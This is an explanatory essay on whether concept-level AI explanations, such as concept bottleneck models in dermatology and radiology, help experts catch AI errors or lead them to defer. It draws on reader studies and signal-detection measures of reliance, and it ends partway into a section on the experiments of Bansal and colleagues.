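# Do concept-level explanations help experts catch AI errors, or make them defer?

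## What a concept-level explanation is and how its effect is measured

A concept-level explanation shows which properties an AI system detected in a case and how those properties bear on its prediction. A person can name and check these properties, such as a striped chest on a bird or a spiky edge on a shadow in a mammogram. Designers offer these explanations mostly to experts, and most often in medicine, where a doctor has to decide whether to follow a prediction or overrule it. Researchers disagree about whether the explanations help doctors notice wrong predictions or only make them agree with predictions more often.

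A dermatologist examines a dark spot through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. An AI system processes the same image and returns "melanoma". Under the diagnosis, it lists two features, black dots at the periphery of the lesion and radial lines along part of its margin, and outlines them in white on the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind and a reader study in which 116 clinicians used it. In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under different kinds of assistance. The system recognizes ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus, an ordinary mole. It returns "melanoma" whenever it detects at least two of the ten melanoma signs.

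The dermatologist can already see the image. The list adds two statements that she can check in a few seconds each, and because the rule requires two signs, the diagnosis depends on both. If the "black dots" turn out to be air bubbles in the gel between lens and skin, only one sign remains, and the lesion no longer counts as a melanoma under the rule. A list of five signs would make the diagnosis much harder to overturn, since she would have to rule out four of them.

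The more dangerous mistake is labeling a melanoma a "nevus". The system then lists reassuring features and omits the sign that should have changed its answer. The clinician can find that sign only by examining the lesion as if she had no help. Whatever the diagnosis, a list of features may also make it seem better supported than the diagnosis alone would. She might check the outlined areas, see something dot-like, and move on.

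### How a concept bottleneck model works

The skin-lesion system computes its diagnosis from its list of signs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named models with this structure and gave a general method for building them. An ordinary image classifier maps pixels directly to a label, while a concept bottleneck model does it in two steps. An encoder, g, turns the image x into a short list of concept scores, one for each property. For an x-ray, these might be 0.93 for "bone spur" and 0.10 for "calcification". A predictor, f, then turns the scores into the label, so the output is f(g(x)). Because f never receives the image, anything in the x-ray that influences the label has to pass through the scores, which is why the layer that holds them is a bottleneck.

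To train both parts, developers need images labeled with both the correct answer and the true value of every concept. For x-rays of arthritic knees, Koh and colleagues used ten concepts that radiologists already use to grade the disease, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Predicting the label from concepts had little effect on accuracy. On knees, the bottleneck model had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level severity scale). On birds, the best bottleneck model mislabeled 19.9% of the photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%.

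The training method affects what a score means. Developers can train g on the concepts alone and f separately on the true concept values, or they can train g and f together by minimizing the label error plus a weight λ times the concept error. If λ is small, joint training can produce scores that help predict the label but don't closely match the concepts they are named after. A score called "bone spur" then includes information about things other than bone spurs, which researchers call leakage.

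Because f uses only the concept scores, a user can correct a score and have the model recompute its prediction. This is called a concept intervention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sparrow whose species the model gets wrong because the encoder missed its striped chest. When the user switches "striped chest" on, f runs again on the edited scores and predicts the right species. The f in that paper is a logistic regression, which adds up fixed weights for the concepts present and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose, with invented weights, that the sum starts at −0.5, a warm-colored eyebrow subtracts 1.5 and a striped chest adds 2.5. If the encoder detects only the eyebrow, the sum is −2, which gives the striped species a probability of 12%. Switching "striped chest" on raises the sum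 to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the bird itself. Koh and colleagues point out that it makes sense only to the extent that the encoder's concept of "striped chest" matches the user's. They estimate the match by testing how accurately g predicts the concepts on images not used in training. In some networks, editing a concept doesn't change the prediction, because the network computes the concepts and the label from the same internal layers without using the concepts to predict the label. On the screen, the list of concepts from such a network looks just like the list from a bottleneck model.

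### Concepts read out afterwards, heat maps and sentences

Many models have no bottleneck, so researchers also try to recover concepts from networks that weren't trained on named concepts. To build a concept activation vector, a technique from 2018, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, for example, records the network's internal activity on each, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped images, represents "striped". The researcher can then shift the activity slightly in that direction and measure how much the model's score for a label changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity by combining a few features from a very large set. It needs no example images of a chosen concept. People or another model then name each feature by looking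 at the inputs that activate it most.

Both methods depend on what the network happened to learn, which may not include the concept an expert cares about in usable form. Koh and colleagues used a linear classifier to read bird attributes out of an ordinary network and got 9.3% of them wrong, against about 3% in their bottleneck models. Even when the reading is accurate, a network can hold the information that a chest is striped without having used it for the label in question. Checking whether it did takes a further test, like the nudge along a concept vector. A bottleneck model doesn't need that test, leakage aside, because its architecture computes the label from the concepts.

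A saliency map, the usual form of explanation in medical imaging, is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. It shows where those regions are, but not which of their properties mattered. This can mislead a dermatologist, as Chanda and colleagues describe. If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion and she finds a suspicious structure there, she will assume that the prediction rested on that structure. But the same region may also contain the edge of a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, and the map cannot show which of them mattered.

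By contrast, written rationales name many properties but are less closely tied to the prediction. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of chest x-rays with 85 doctors and medical students, used a model that predicts a finding, such as pneumonia, and then generates a sentence of evidence for it. The part that generates the sentence takes the predicted finding as input and learned its phrasing from real radiology reports. If the finding is wrong, the model will probably still generate the kind of sentence a radiologist would write to support it.

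### Correct, faithful and plausible

Kayser and colleagues distinguish three properties that people tend to confuse when they call an explanation good. An explanation is factually correct if what it states about the case is true. They had three radiologists score this from 1 to 7. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

An explanation can be correct and plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, and a faithful one can be false. Suppose a model labels a lesion "melanoma" because of an ink mark beside it, and a text generator adds that radial lines run along the margin. If the lines are there, the sentence is correct and plausible, but it gives the dermatologist a reason to accept a diagnosis that had nothing to do with them. Now suppose a bottleneck model counts an air bubble as a black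 dot. Its explanation is false but faithful, because the supposed dot did go into the count. This false explanation is much more useful for catching errors, because the dermatologist sees the bubble and knows that the diagnosis rested on it.

A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong diagnosis. For example, a harmless mole can have two signs of melanoma. The encoder then detects both correctly and the rule returns "melanoma", so the diagnosis is wrong even though the explanation is correct, faithful and plausible. Dermatologists know such moles well enough that the vocabulary of Chanda and colleagues includes the category "melanoma simulator". This is an odd concept, because it is a judgment about the lesion rather than a visible feature of it. But it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus, because one annotator had chosen it for most of the nevus images.

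Judging factual correctness also requires a reliable record of which features are present. When Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians picked for the same lesion, the average overlap was 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27. A dermatologist who disputes a listed feature may therefore have found a model error, or she may only be disagreeing as she would with another clinician. Annotations can be wrong too. Bogani and colleagues note that the standard bird data assign attributes by species, so a bird photographed from behind can be labelled as having a striped breast even though its breast isn't visible.

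### Accuracy and errors caught

To find out what an explanation does to an expert's decisions, a researcher needs cases in which the AI is wrong, and a way of counting that keeps them apart from the rest. Let p be the proportion of cases in which the AI is right, a the rate at which experts accept right advice, and w the rate at which they accept wrong advice. In a task with two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer. The experts' accuracy is therefore

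accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w).

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the sum of correct adherence and correct overriding. One can rise while the other falls.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, experts accept 85% of its right advice and 45% of its wrong advice. They get 68 of the 80 cases right by accepting the advice and 11 of the other 20 right by rejecting it, for an accuracy of 79%. With explanations, they accept 92% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. They now get 73.6 cases right by accepting and 8 by rejecting, so accuracy rises 2.6 points to 81.6%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, even though the experts now catch 8 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 11.

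Two explanations can lead to the same accuracy but differ greatly in how many of the AI's errors people catch. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept half of its advice at random, so they score 50%. One explanation lowers acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both bring accuracy to 60%. The people who accept 30% of the advice catch all of the AI's errors but also reject much of its correct advice, while those who accept 90% catch none of the errors.

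Whether the extra accuracy in the 80-in-100 example is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the explanations, the experts rejected right advice 5.6 fewer times but accepted wrong advice 3 more times. The explanations therefore did net harm if accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. In dermoscopy, the comparison is more complicated because the harm depends on the diagnosis. Accepting a wrong "nevus" and rejecting a right "melanoma" both leave a cancer in place. A careful study would therefore report a and w separately for each diagnosis.

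### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory can be used to describe what changed in the example. In this theory, the expert forms an impression of how sound the advice is in each case. Correct advice seems sounder on average than wrong advice, but the two distributions of impressions overlap. She sets a threshold and accepts any advice that seems sounder than that. How often she accepts correct and wrong advice then depends on how far apart the two distributions are and where she sets the threshold.

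The distance between the averages of the two spreads, in standard deviations, is her discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). At zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) puts it in its summary of the theory, the detector cannot tell signal from noise. Both quantities follow from the acceptance rates:

d′ = z(a) − z(w), and c = −½[z(a) + z(w)],

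where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The second quantity, c, gives the position of the threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this scheme for advice from AI, with acceptance of right advice as the "hit" and acceptance of wrong advice as the "false alarm". A negative c then means a general inclination to accept. Some researchers start from the other end and call a corrected error the hit, which turns the sign of c around and leaves d′ as it was.

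For the experts who saw only the AI's predictions, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is about 1.16. With explanations, the values are 1.41 and 0.25, and d′ is about 1.15. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong has not changed, but c has fallen from −0.46 to −0.83. This means they are more ready to accept the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, which this field calls deference. Error detection means rejecting wrong advice while still accepting right advice, so an explanation that improved it would have to raise d′.

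The same pattern appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people without professional expertise to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. These partial verdicts are not strictly concepts, but they too let a person inspect what went into a prediction. Participants who saw them accepted right advice in 74.7% of cases, up from 69.8%, and overrode wrong advice in 35.8%, down from 41.9%. The accuracy formula gives a gain of 2.2 points from these rates, which matches the gain reported in the paper, though it was not statistically significant. The same rates give a d′ of 0.31 without the partial verdicts and 0.30 with them. The shift came entirely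 from cases in which the two partial verdicts agreed, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

It can be reasonable for an expert to lower her threshold for accepting advice. If she cares only about accuracy, has a d′ of 1.16 and works with an AI that is right 80% of the time, her best policy is to accept about 96% of the right advice and 73% of the wrong. Her accuracy is then 82.3%, and she catches about 5 errors in 20, fewer than the experts in the example caught even with explanations. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) makes the underlying point that if an AI beats the human on average and its errors follow no pattern a person could spot, the human should always follow it. The threshold should be higher when accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does five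 times the harm, the same expert should accept only about 65% of the right advice and 22% of the wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the harm a mistake would do.

Deferring makes more sense when the AI is more accurate. The table repeats the example with the same acceptance rates but an AI that is right in 95 of 100 cases.

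| | AI right in 80 of 100 | AI right in 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with bare predictions | 79.0% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy with explanations | 81.6% | 89.4% |
| Errors caught with bare predictions | 11 of 20 | 2.75 of 5 |
| Errors caught with explanations | 8 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The same change in behavior now raises accuracy by 5.9 points instead of 2.6. It would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 68% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general relationship for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong and accept both at the same rate A. These people's accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A, where p is the AI's accuracy, and they can never do better than the AI alone. Accepting advice 10 points more often adds 6 points to their accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time and 9 points when it is right 95% of the time.

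Even with explanations, the experts in the right-hand column do worse than the AI alone, at 89.4% against 95%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would want them to accept even more of the AI's answers. An expert who can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as they can would maximize accuracy by accepting so many that she caught only about one error in forty, which leaves little reason to have her review them. The table probably also overstates how well she would do, because it holds w fixed, and the errors that remain in a better system are likely to be harder to see.

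In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) recommend signal detection theory for human oversight in general, including oversight of unfair outputs, because, they argue, oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. Researchers can then classify changes in a system, a task or a person by whether they affect people's sensitivity to errors, their tendency to report errors, or both.

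### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

The rates a and w have a weakness. An expert who accepts right advice may have been persuaded by it, or she may have held the same opinion before the AI produced anything. Schemmer and colleagues get around this by asking for a decision first, then showing the advice, then asking again. They set aside every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, because in those cases nobody can tell whom the person relied on. Two rates remain, and they have become standard:

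- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she adopted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, takes its definition of appropriate reliance from the same line of work. Under that definition, people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act accordingly.

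These rates can be related to a and w if we know how accurate the experts are alone. Suppose the experts in the 80-in-100 example would get 70% right unaided, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong, and never abandon an answer that the AI shares. Of the 80 cases with right advice, they start out wrong in 24. They switch to the AI's answer in 12 of those with bare predictions and 17.6 with explanations, so the adoption rate rises from 50% to 73%. Of the 20 cases with wrong advice, they start out right in 14. They keep their answer in 11 of those with bare predictions and 8 with explanations, so the resistance rate falls from 79% to 57%. In the other 6 cases, which neither rate covers, the experts independently make the same mistake as the AI. A list of concepts might in principle help catch these errors too, by pointing the expert to a feature that she and the model had both misread.

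Explanations can also push the two rates in opposite directions in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included similar examples with other kinds. People who saw examples adopted right advice more often than people who saw only the features behind a prediction, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

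People may start out too reluctant to accept AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten data sets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. They were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong (a d′ of roughly 0.4) and markedly reluctant to accept it. Some extra deference would be an improvement for people like these.

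In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model had been right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where only they had been right. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers warn that average accuracy can rise even as physicians more often give up a correct answer for an incorrect one, which they consider the more dangerous kind of error.

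Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking for a first decision because in many real workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Experiments without a first decision are closer to such workplaces but can measure only a and w.

In any such pair of rates, the rate for wrong advice is based on far fewer cases. The 46 physicians made 736 decisions, but only 48 combined a correct first answer with wrong advice, so the true rate behind the 64.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, each participant judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two. Someone who rejects both has a w of zero, for which z is infinite and d′ has no usable value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of errors caught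 and one to the number of errors shown. Two out of two then becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 83%.

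## The case that concepts let experts check a model

A radiologist who gets only the words "severe arthritis" from a model can accept or reject the grade. To choose well, she has to grade the x-ray herself, and if her grade differs from the model's, she can't find out why. Koh and colleagues start with a radiologist in this position who wants to know whether the model scored the joint space as too narrow, and whether the grade would change if she entered a bone spur that the model had missed. She can't find out either from an ordinary network. With a concept bottleneck model, she can look up the joint-space score and enter the bone spur to see whether the grade changes.

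A list of concepts breaks the prediction into smaller claims that an expert can compare with the image. Because she learned these same concepts in her training, checking one should take her less effort than repeating the whole diagnosis. If a claim is false, she has reason to doubt the prediction that depends on it, and once she corrects the claim, the model can recompute its answer. According to Bogani and colleagues, people usually assume that users of concept bottleneck models will notice concepts the model wrongly detected or missed, and will therefore rely on the model appropriately. Users can also change a concept to see how fragile the prediction is. A grade that drops when a radiologist removes one doubtful bone spur deserves a closer look than one that stays the same.

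### Checking the parts instead of the whole

Suppose a model predicts a list of concepts g(x) from an image x, and a predictor f turns that list into a label. Let c be the true concepts and y the right label, and assume that f always gives the right label when it receives the true concepts, so that f(c) = y. If the model's output f(g(x)) is wrong, then at least one concept in g(x) must be wrong. An expert who checks the whole list and finds no mistake has therefore verified the diagnosis without making it herself.

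A model can get a concept wrong and still reach the right label. For example, if two signs of melanoma are enough for the diagnosis and the model counts three, one of them false, the diagnosis is still right. Recomputing the prediction with the concept corrected shows whether the mistake changed the answer.

How much work the expert saves depends on the task. Koh and colleagues expect corrections to be most useful where the stakes are high or where people can identify the concepts more easily than the label. For example, someone who can't tell 200 bird species apart can still see that a wing is black, and the model can then use that to help identify the species. The saving is less obvious for a radiologist, because finding the bone spurs and the narrowed joint space is most of the work of grading a knee. The ten concepts in the knee model are bone spurs at four sites, hardened bone at the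 same four, and narrowing on the two sides of the joint. A radiologist can quickly confirm a spur at a site the model has flagged, but still has to look at all the sites to make sure the model missed none.

Chanda and colleagues steered their skin-lesion system toward features that dermatologists already use, so that clinicians could check its explanations. Its rule of two signs resembles a checklist from clinical practice. They acknowledge that this approach gives up any patterns the system might have found that people don't see, but they think familiar explanations that users can verify are worth more in a setting like melanoma detection.

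### The interpretability gap

An expert can find that a claim such as "black dots at the periphery" is false, but a heat map gives her no such claim to check. It shows only a location, as in the earlier example of the ruler and the ink mark, and she has to supply the reason. Chanda and colleagues call this missing step the interpretability gap. Since she is looking for medical reasons, she will tend to find one and count it as support for the diagnosis, even though it came from her. If the region contains nothing of medical interest, she can't tell what the diagnosis was based on.

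Chanda and colleagues build on Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which illustrates the problem with a photograph of a husky. The heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first map might well think it explained how the network recognized a dog.

Rudin's wider objection applies to any explanation that a second model produces for a first. If the second model reproduced the first exactly, nobody would need the first, so the second must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the user can't tell whether a given case falls in the other 10%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the two models use the same features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether a released prisoner will be arrested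 again. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. A judge who relied on the second model would then see a reason that played no part in the first model's prediction.

Rudin's remedy is to build models whose explanation is the computation itself. One such network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. A concept bottleneck model meets this standard only in the step from concepts to prediction. The encoder that identifies concepts such as "bone spur" is as opaque as an ordinary network, but a radiologist can check the image for the spur.

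A readable model also lets people see what a prediction leaves out. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see the inputs would know to weigh the crime separately. Similarly, a doctor who knew something about a patient could see that it wasn't on the model's list of concepts and weigh it herself.

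Some critics would rely on thorough testing instead of explanations. Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is necessary, but they hold that clinicians also need to see the grounds for a diagnosis before they can justifiably trust it. I think the best reason for this is that testing is limited in what it can measure.

A validation study measures how often a system is wrong. One system was wrong about one in five lesions in its test images, but a dermatologist can't tell from that error rate whether it is wrong about the lesion in front of her.

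In medicine, any accuracy lost by using concepts seems acceptably small, at least on the tests below. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that a data set usually permits many models of about equal accuracy, at least one of which is probably interpretable. The skin-lesion system fits this, with a balanced accuracy of 81% against 80% for an ordinary network. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, added a concept bottleneck to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and found a large loss on bird photographs but a small one on breast images. Accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 85.7% to 67.0%. The chance that the model scored a random cancer above a random benign case fell from 93.5% to 91.8% on breast ultrasound and from 82.4% to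 81.8% on mammograms.

### Correcting concepts in simulation

The claim that corrections repair predictions goes back to a simulation by Koh and colleagues. On x-rays held out of training, they replaced one of the model's concept scores with the recorded value, reran f and measured the new error, then replaced a second score as well, and so on. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on the four-level severity scale.

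For birds, they corrected related attributes together, because a person who reports that a wing is red has also ruled out black. Accuracy again improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups. They picked the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that with the same number of corrections, a better way of selecting concepts can reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline.

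In the simulation by Koh and colleagues, the experimenters substituted the true concept values themselves rather than having radiologists or birdwatchers correct the model. They used what they call an oracle, a procedure that looks up the recorded value of any concept. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that the result doesn't show whether people working with such a model would see the same gain. A person, unlike the oracle, might overlook a wrong concept, change a right one or get tired.

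The oracle also had information that a user would lack. Crowdworkers had labeled the bird photographs, and their labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues assigned attributes to whole species by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. To correct a wing color, the oracle therefore looked up the typical color for the bird's true species, which the model was supposed to identify. Koh and colleagues left out body parts that weren't visible in a photograph, but they still call the bird results "optimistic", since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike.

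The knee results are closer to what a user could achieve, because most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues say the results hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but that showing this would require more careful human studies. The recorded values also partly reflected who had arthritis, because radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in people with arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A corrected value of "no bone spur" could therefore mean that nobody had looked for one because the knees seemed healthy.

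The simulation shows that concept errors cause a good part of the prediction errors, and that correcting the concepts improves the predictions. How much depends on how the predictor was trained. Without corrections, a predictor trained on true concept values did slightly worse than the others, but it did best once the experimenters had corrected all ten concepts. A hospital might therefore choose one model if it expects its doctors to correct the concepts and another if it expects them only to read the list.

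### Conditions for a useful check

An expert can only check a concept that she can see and that has a reasonably clear definition, such as wing color. Many signs in dermoscopy are harder to check, judging by how little the clinicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues overlapped in the features they picked. The model's list of concepts must also contain everything that matters, or the logical argument above fails. Harmanani and colleagues observe that radiologists sometimes worry about a breast lesion because of subtle cues, even when each feature looks benign. A model restricted to those features could report all of them correctly and still miss the cancer.

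The model must also detect most concepts accurately. The best bird model of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of the attributes wrong, or three or four of the 112 per photograph. If those mistakes cluster in the photographs that the model mislabels, they help a user spot wrong predictions. But if they are spread evenly, nearly every photograph has one, usually alongside a correct species, and a user who rejected the prediction each time would reject many correct ones. A perfect encoder would not help her catch errors either, because the remaining wrong predictions would come from f or from concepts missing from the list, and she would find nothing to correct.

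Concepts can reveal some of the mistakes that a heat map leaves ambiguous. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network mislabeled 62.7% of the photographs, while the best bottleneck models mislabeled 48.2%. Concept errors rose to about 7%, so the backgrounds had disturbed the encoder too. But a user can see when the model reports a white wing on a black bird, a clue she wouldn't get from a species name alone.

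Checking a concept is useful only if the prediction depends on it. Harmanani and colleagues propose a system that computes its diagnosis directly from the image features and computes concepts in parallel. A language model then writes an explanation from both the diagnosis and the concepts. The system outperformed the bottleneck models in their comparison, but correcting one of its concepts would not change the diagnosis. A prediction can also depend only partly on the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to corrections.

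Finally, users have to be willing to check, which the simulation took for granted. They are unlikely to go through 112 attributes for each photograph. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to spare participants effort. Even a short list takes time, and in the study by Furby and colleagues, only 7 of the 12 participants with dermatology expertise changed any concept.

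Where these conditions hold, experts who see concepts should accept less wrong advice than experts who see only the prediction, without rejecting more right advice. In the example of an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, experts who saw only the prediction accepted 85% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong. If seeing concepts lowered the share of wrong advice they accepted to 25% and didn't change how much right advice they accepted, they would catch 15 of the 20 errors instead of 11. Their accuracy would rise from 79% to 83%, and d′ from 1.16 to about 1.71. The improvement should come mainly from cases in which the model got a visible concept wrong, with little or none from cases in which it read every concept correctly but still reached the wrong answer.

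## The case that explanations make experts defer

Critics of explanations expect a list of concepts to make experts defer to the AI rather than catch its errors. In their view, a dermatologist who reads "black dots at the periphery" under a wrong diagnosis of melanoma is more likely to accept it than if she had read the diagnosis alone, even if she is careful. The system lists the signs that support whatever it has predicted, so when it is wrong, she sees the best available case for the mistake, usually before she has formed her own opinion.

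Explanations could make experts defer in four ways. An expert may take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation's content. If the explanation names a feature, she may read an ambiguous image to fit it. A fluent explanation may make her feel that she understands. If she is busy, she may put effort into the explanation that she would otherwise have put into the case.

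### Four mechanisms of deference

People respond to the form of a reason as well as to its content. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the experimenter had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when given the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

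Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Of the ten people who saw no explanation, none chose the salad. Four of ten chose it when the app displayed a message that it was the best option "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and so did four of ten who saw a real explanation about calories and nutritional values. With groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo explanation also had some content, because it included a claim that the salad was the best option.

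A larger experiment found almost no effect of useless explanations. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, had 300 laypeople rate ten health statements before and after an AI called each one true or false. Averaged over the statements, 58% of the people who saw only the verdict moved toward it, compared with 60% with an irrelevant or vague explanation and 69% with a plausible one. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, even found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. So an explanation probably does little to make people defer when they can see that it is useless, but a list of correct medical terms will rarely look useless to a doctor.

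A named feature can also change what an expert sees. Suppose a dark speck in a dermoscopy image could be a black dot or an air bubble. If the AI's explanation mentions black dots, a dermatologist is more likely to see a dot, and she will then feel that she has confirmed the sign herself. This could happen even if she distrusted the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe something similar in text. When an AI highlighted the positive first sentence of a review, readers could easily stop there and overlook the negative ending. They connect this with anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first information received. Anchoring may also be why a wrong suggested category can mislead a radiologist reading a mammogram.

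Experts may defer to AI advice even when they distrust it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarizes a 2020 talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who studies machine learning in health care. Experts in her research rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but they were as likely as novices to base their final decision on it.

A clear explanation can make people feel that they understand a prediction when they don't. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's summary of their argument, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who read long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In the experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues, a language model wrote arguments for and against each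 statement, and participants saw only one side. Plausible explanations had their largest effect where the AI was wrong. They raised the share of people who moved toward wrong advice from 55% to 72%, and toward right advice from 60% to 66%. The majority started out right on three of the five statements that the AI got wrong. Plausible explanations overturned all three majorities, while the AI's verdict alone overturned none.

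Plausible explanations don't always persuade people, though. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful reasons than when it gave none.

A list of concepts is short and clear, so it could easily produce this false sense of understanding, even though the encoder behind it is opaque. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations in general either capture the model's full computation and overload the reader, or are simple enough to follow but leave most of it out.

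Finally, reading an explanation takes attention away from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, as they accepted or declined an AI's suggested changes to a nursing schedule. Adding a one-line explanation to each suggestion reduced the median share of viewing time spent on the schedule from 71.2% to 63.5%. Staff accepted about 4.5 of six suggestions either way. But the researchers didn't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so the staff may still have become worse at telling them apart.

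In diagnosis, the loss of attention would do the most harm when the model has missed a sign. Some people avoid this loss by barely reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often didn't consider the explanation in detail, especially when the AI agreed with them. People who skip an explanation can't use it to find a mistake they share with the AI.

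### Equal accuracy, different errors

By 2020, several experiments had shown that people made better decisions when an AI explained its predictions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores. To test whether explanations did more than increase agreement, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

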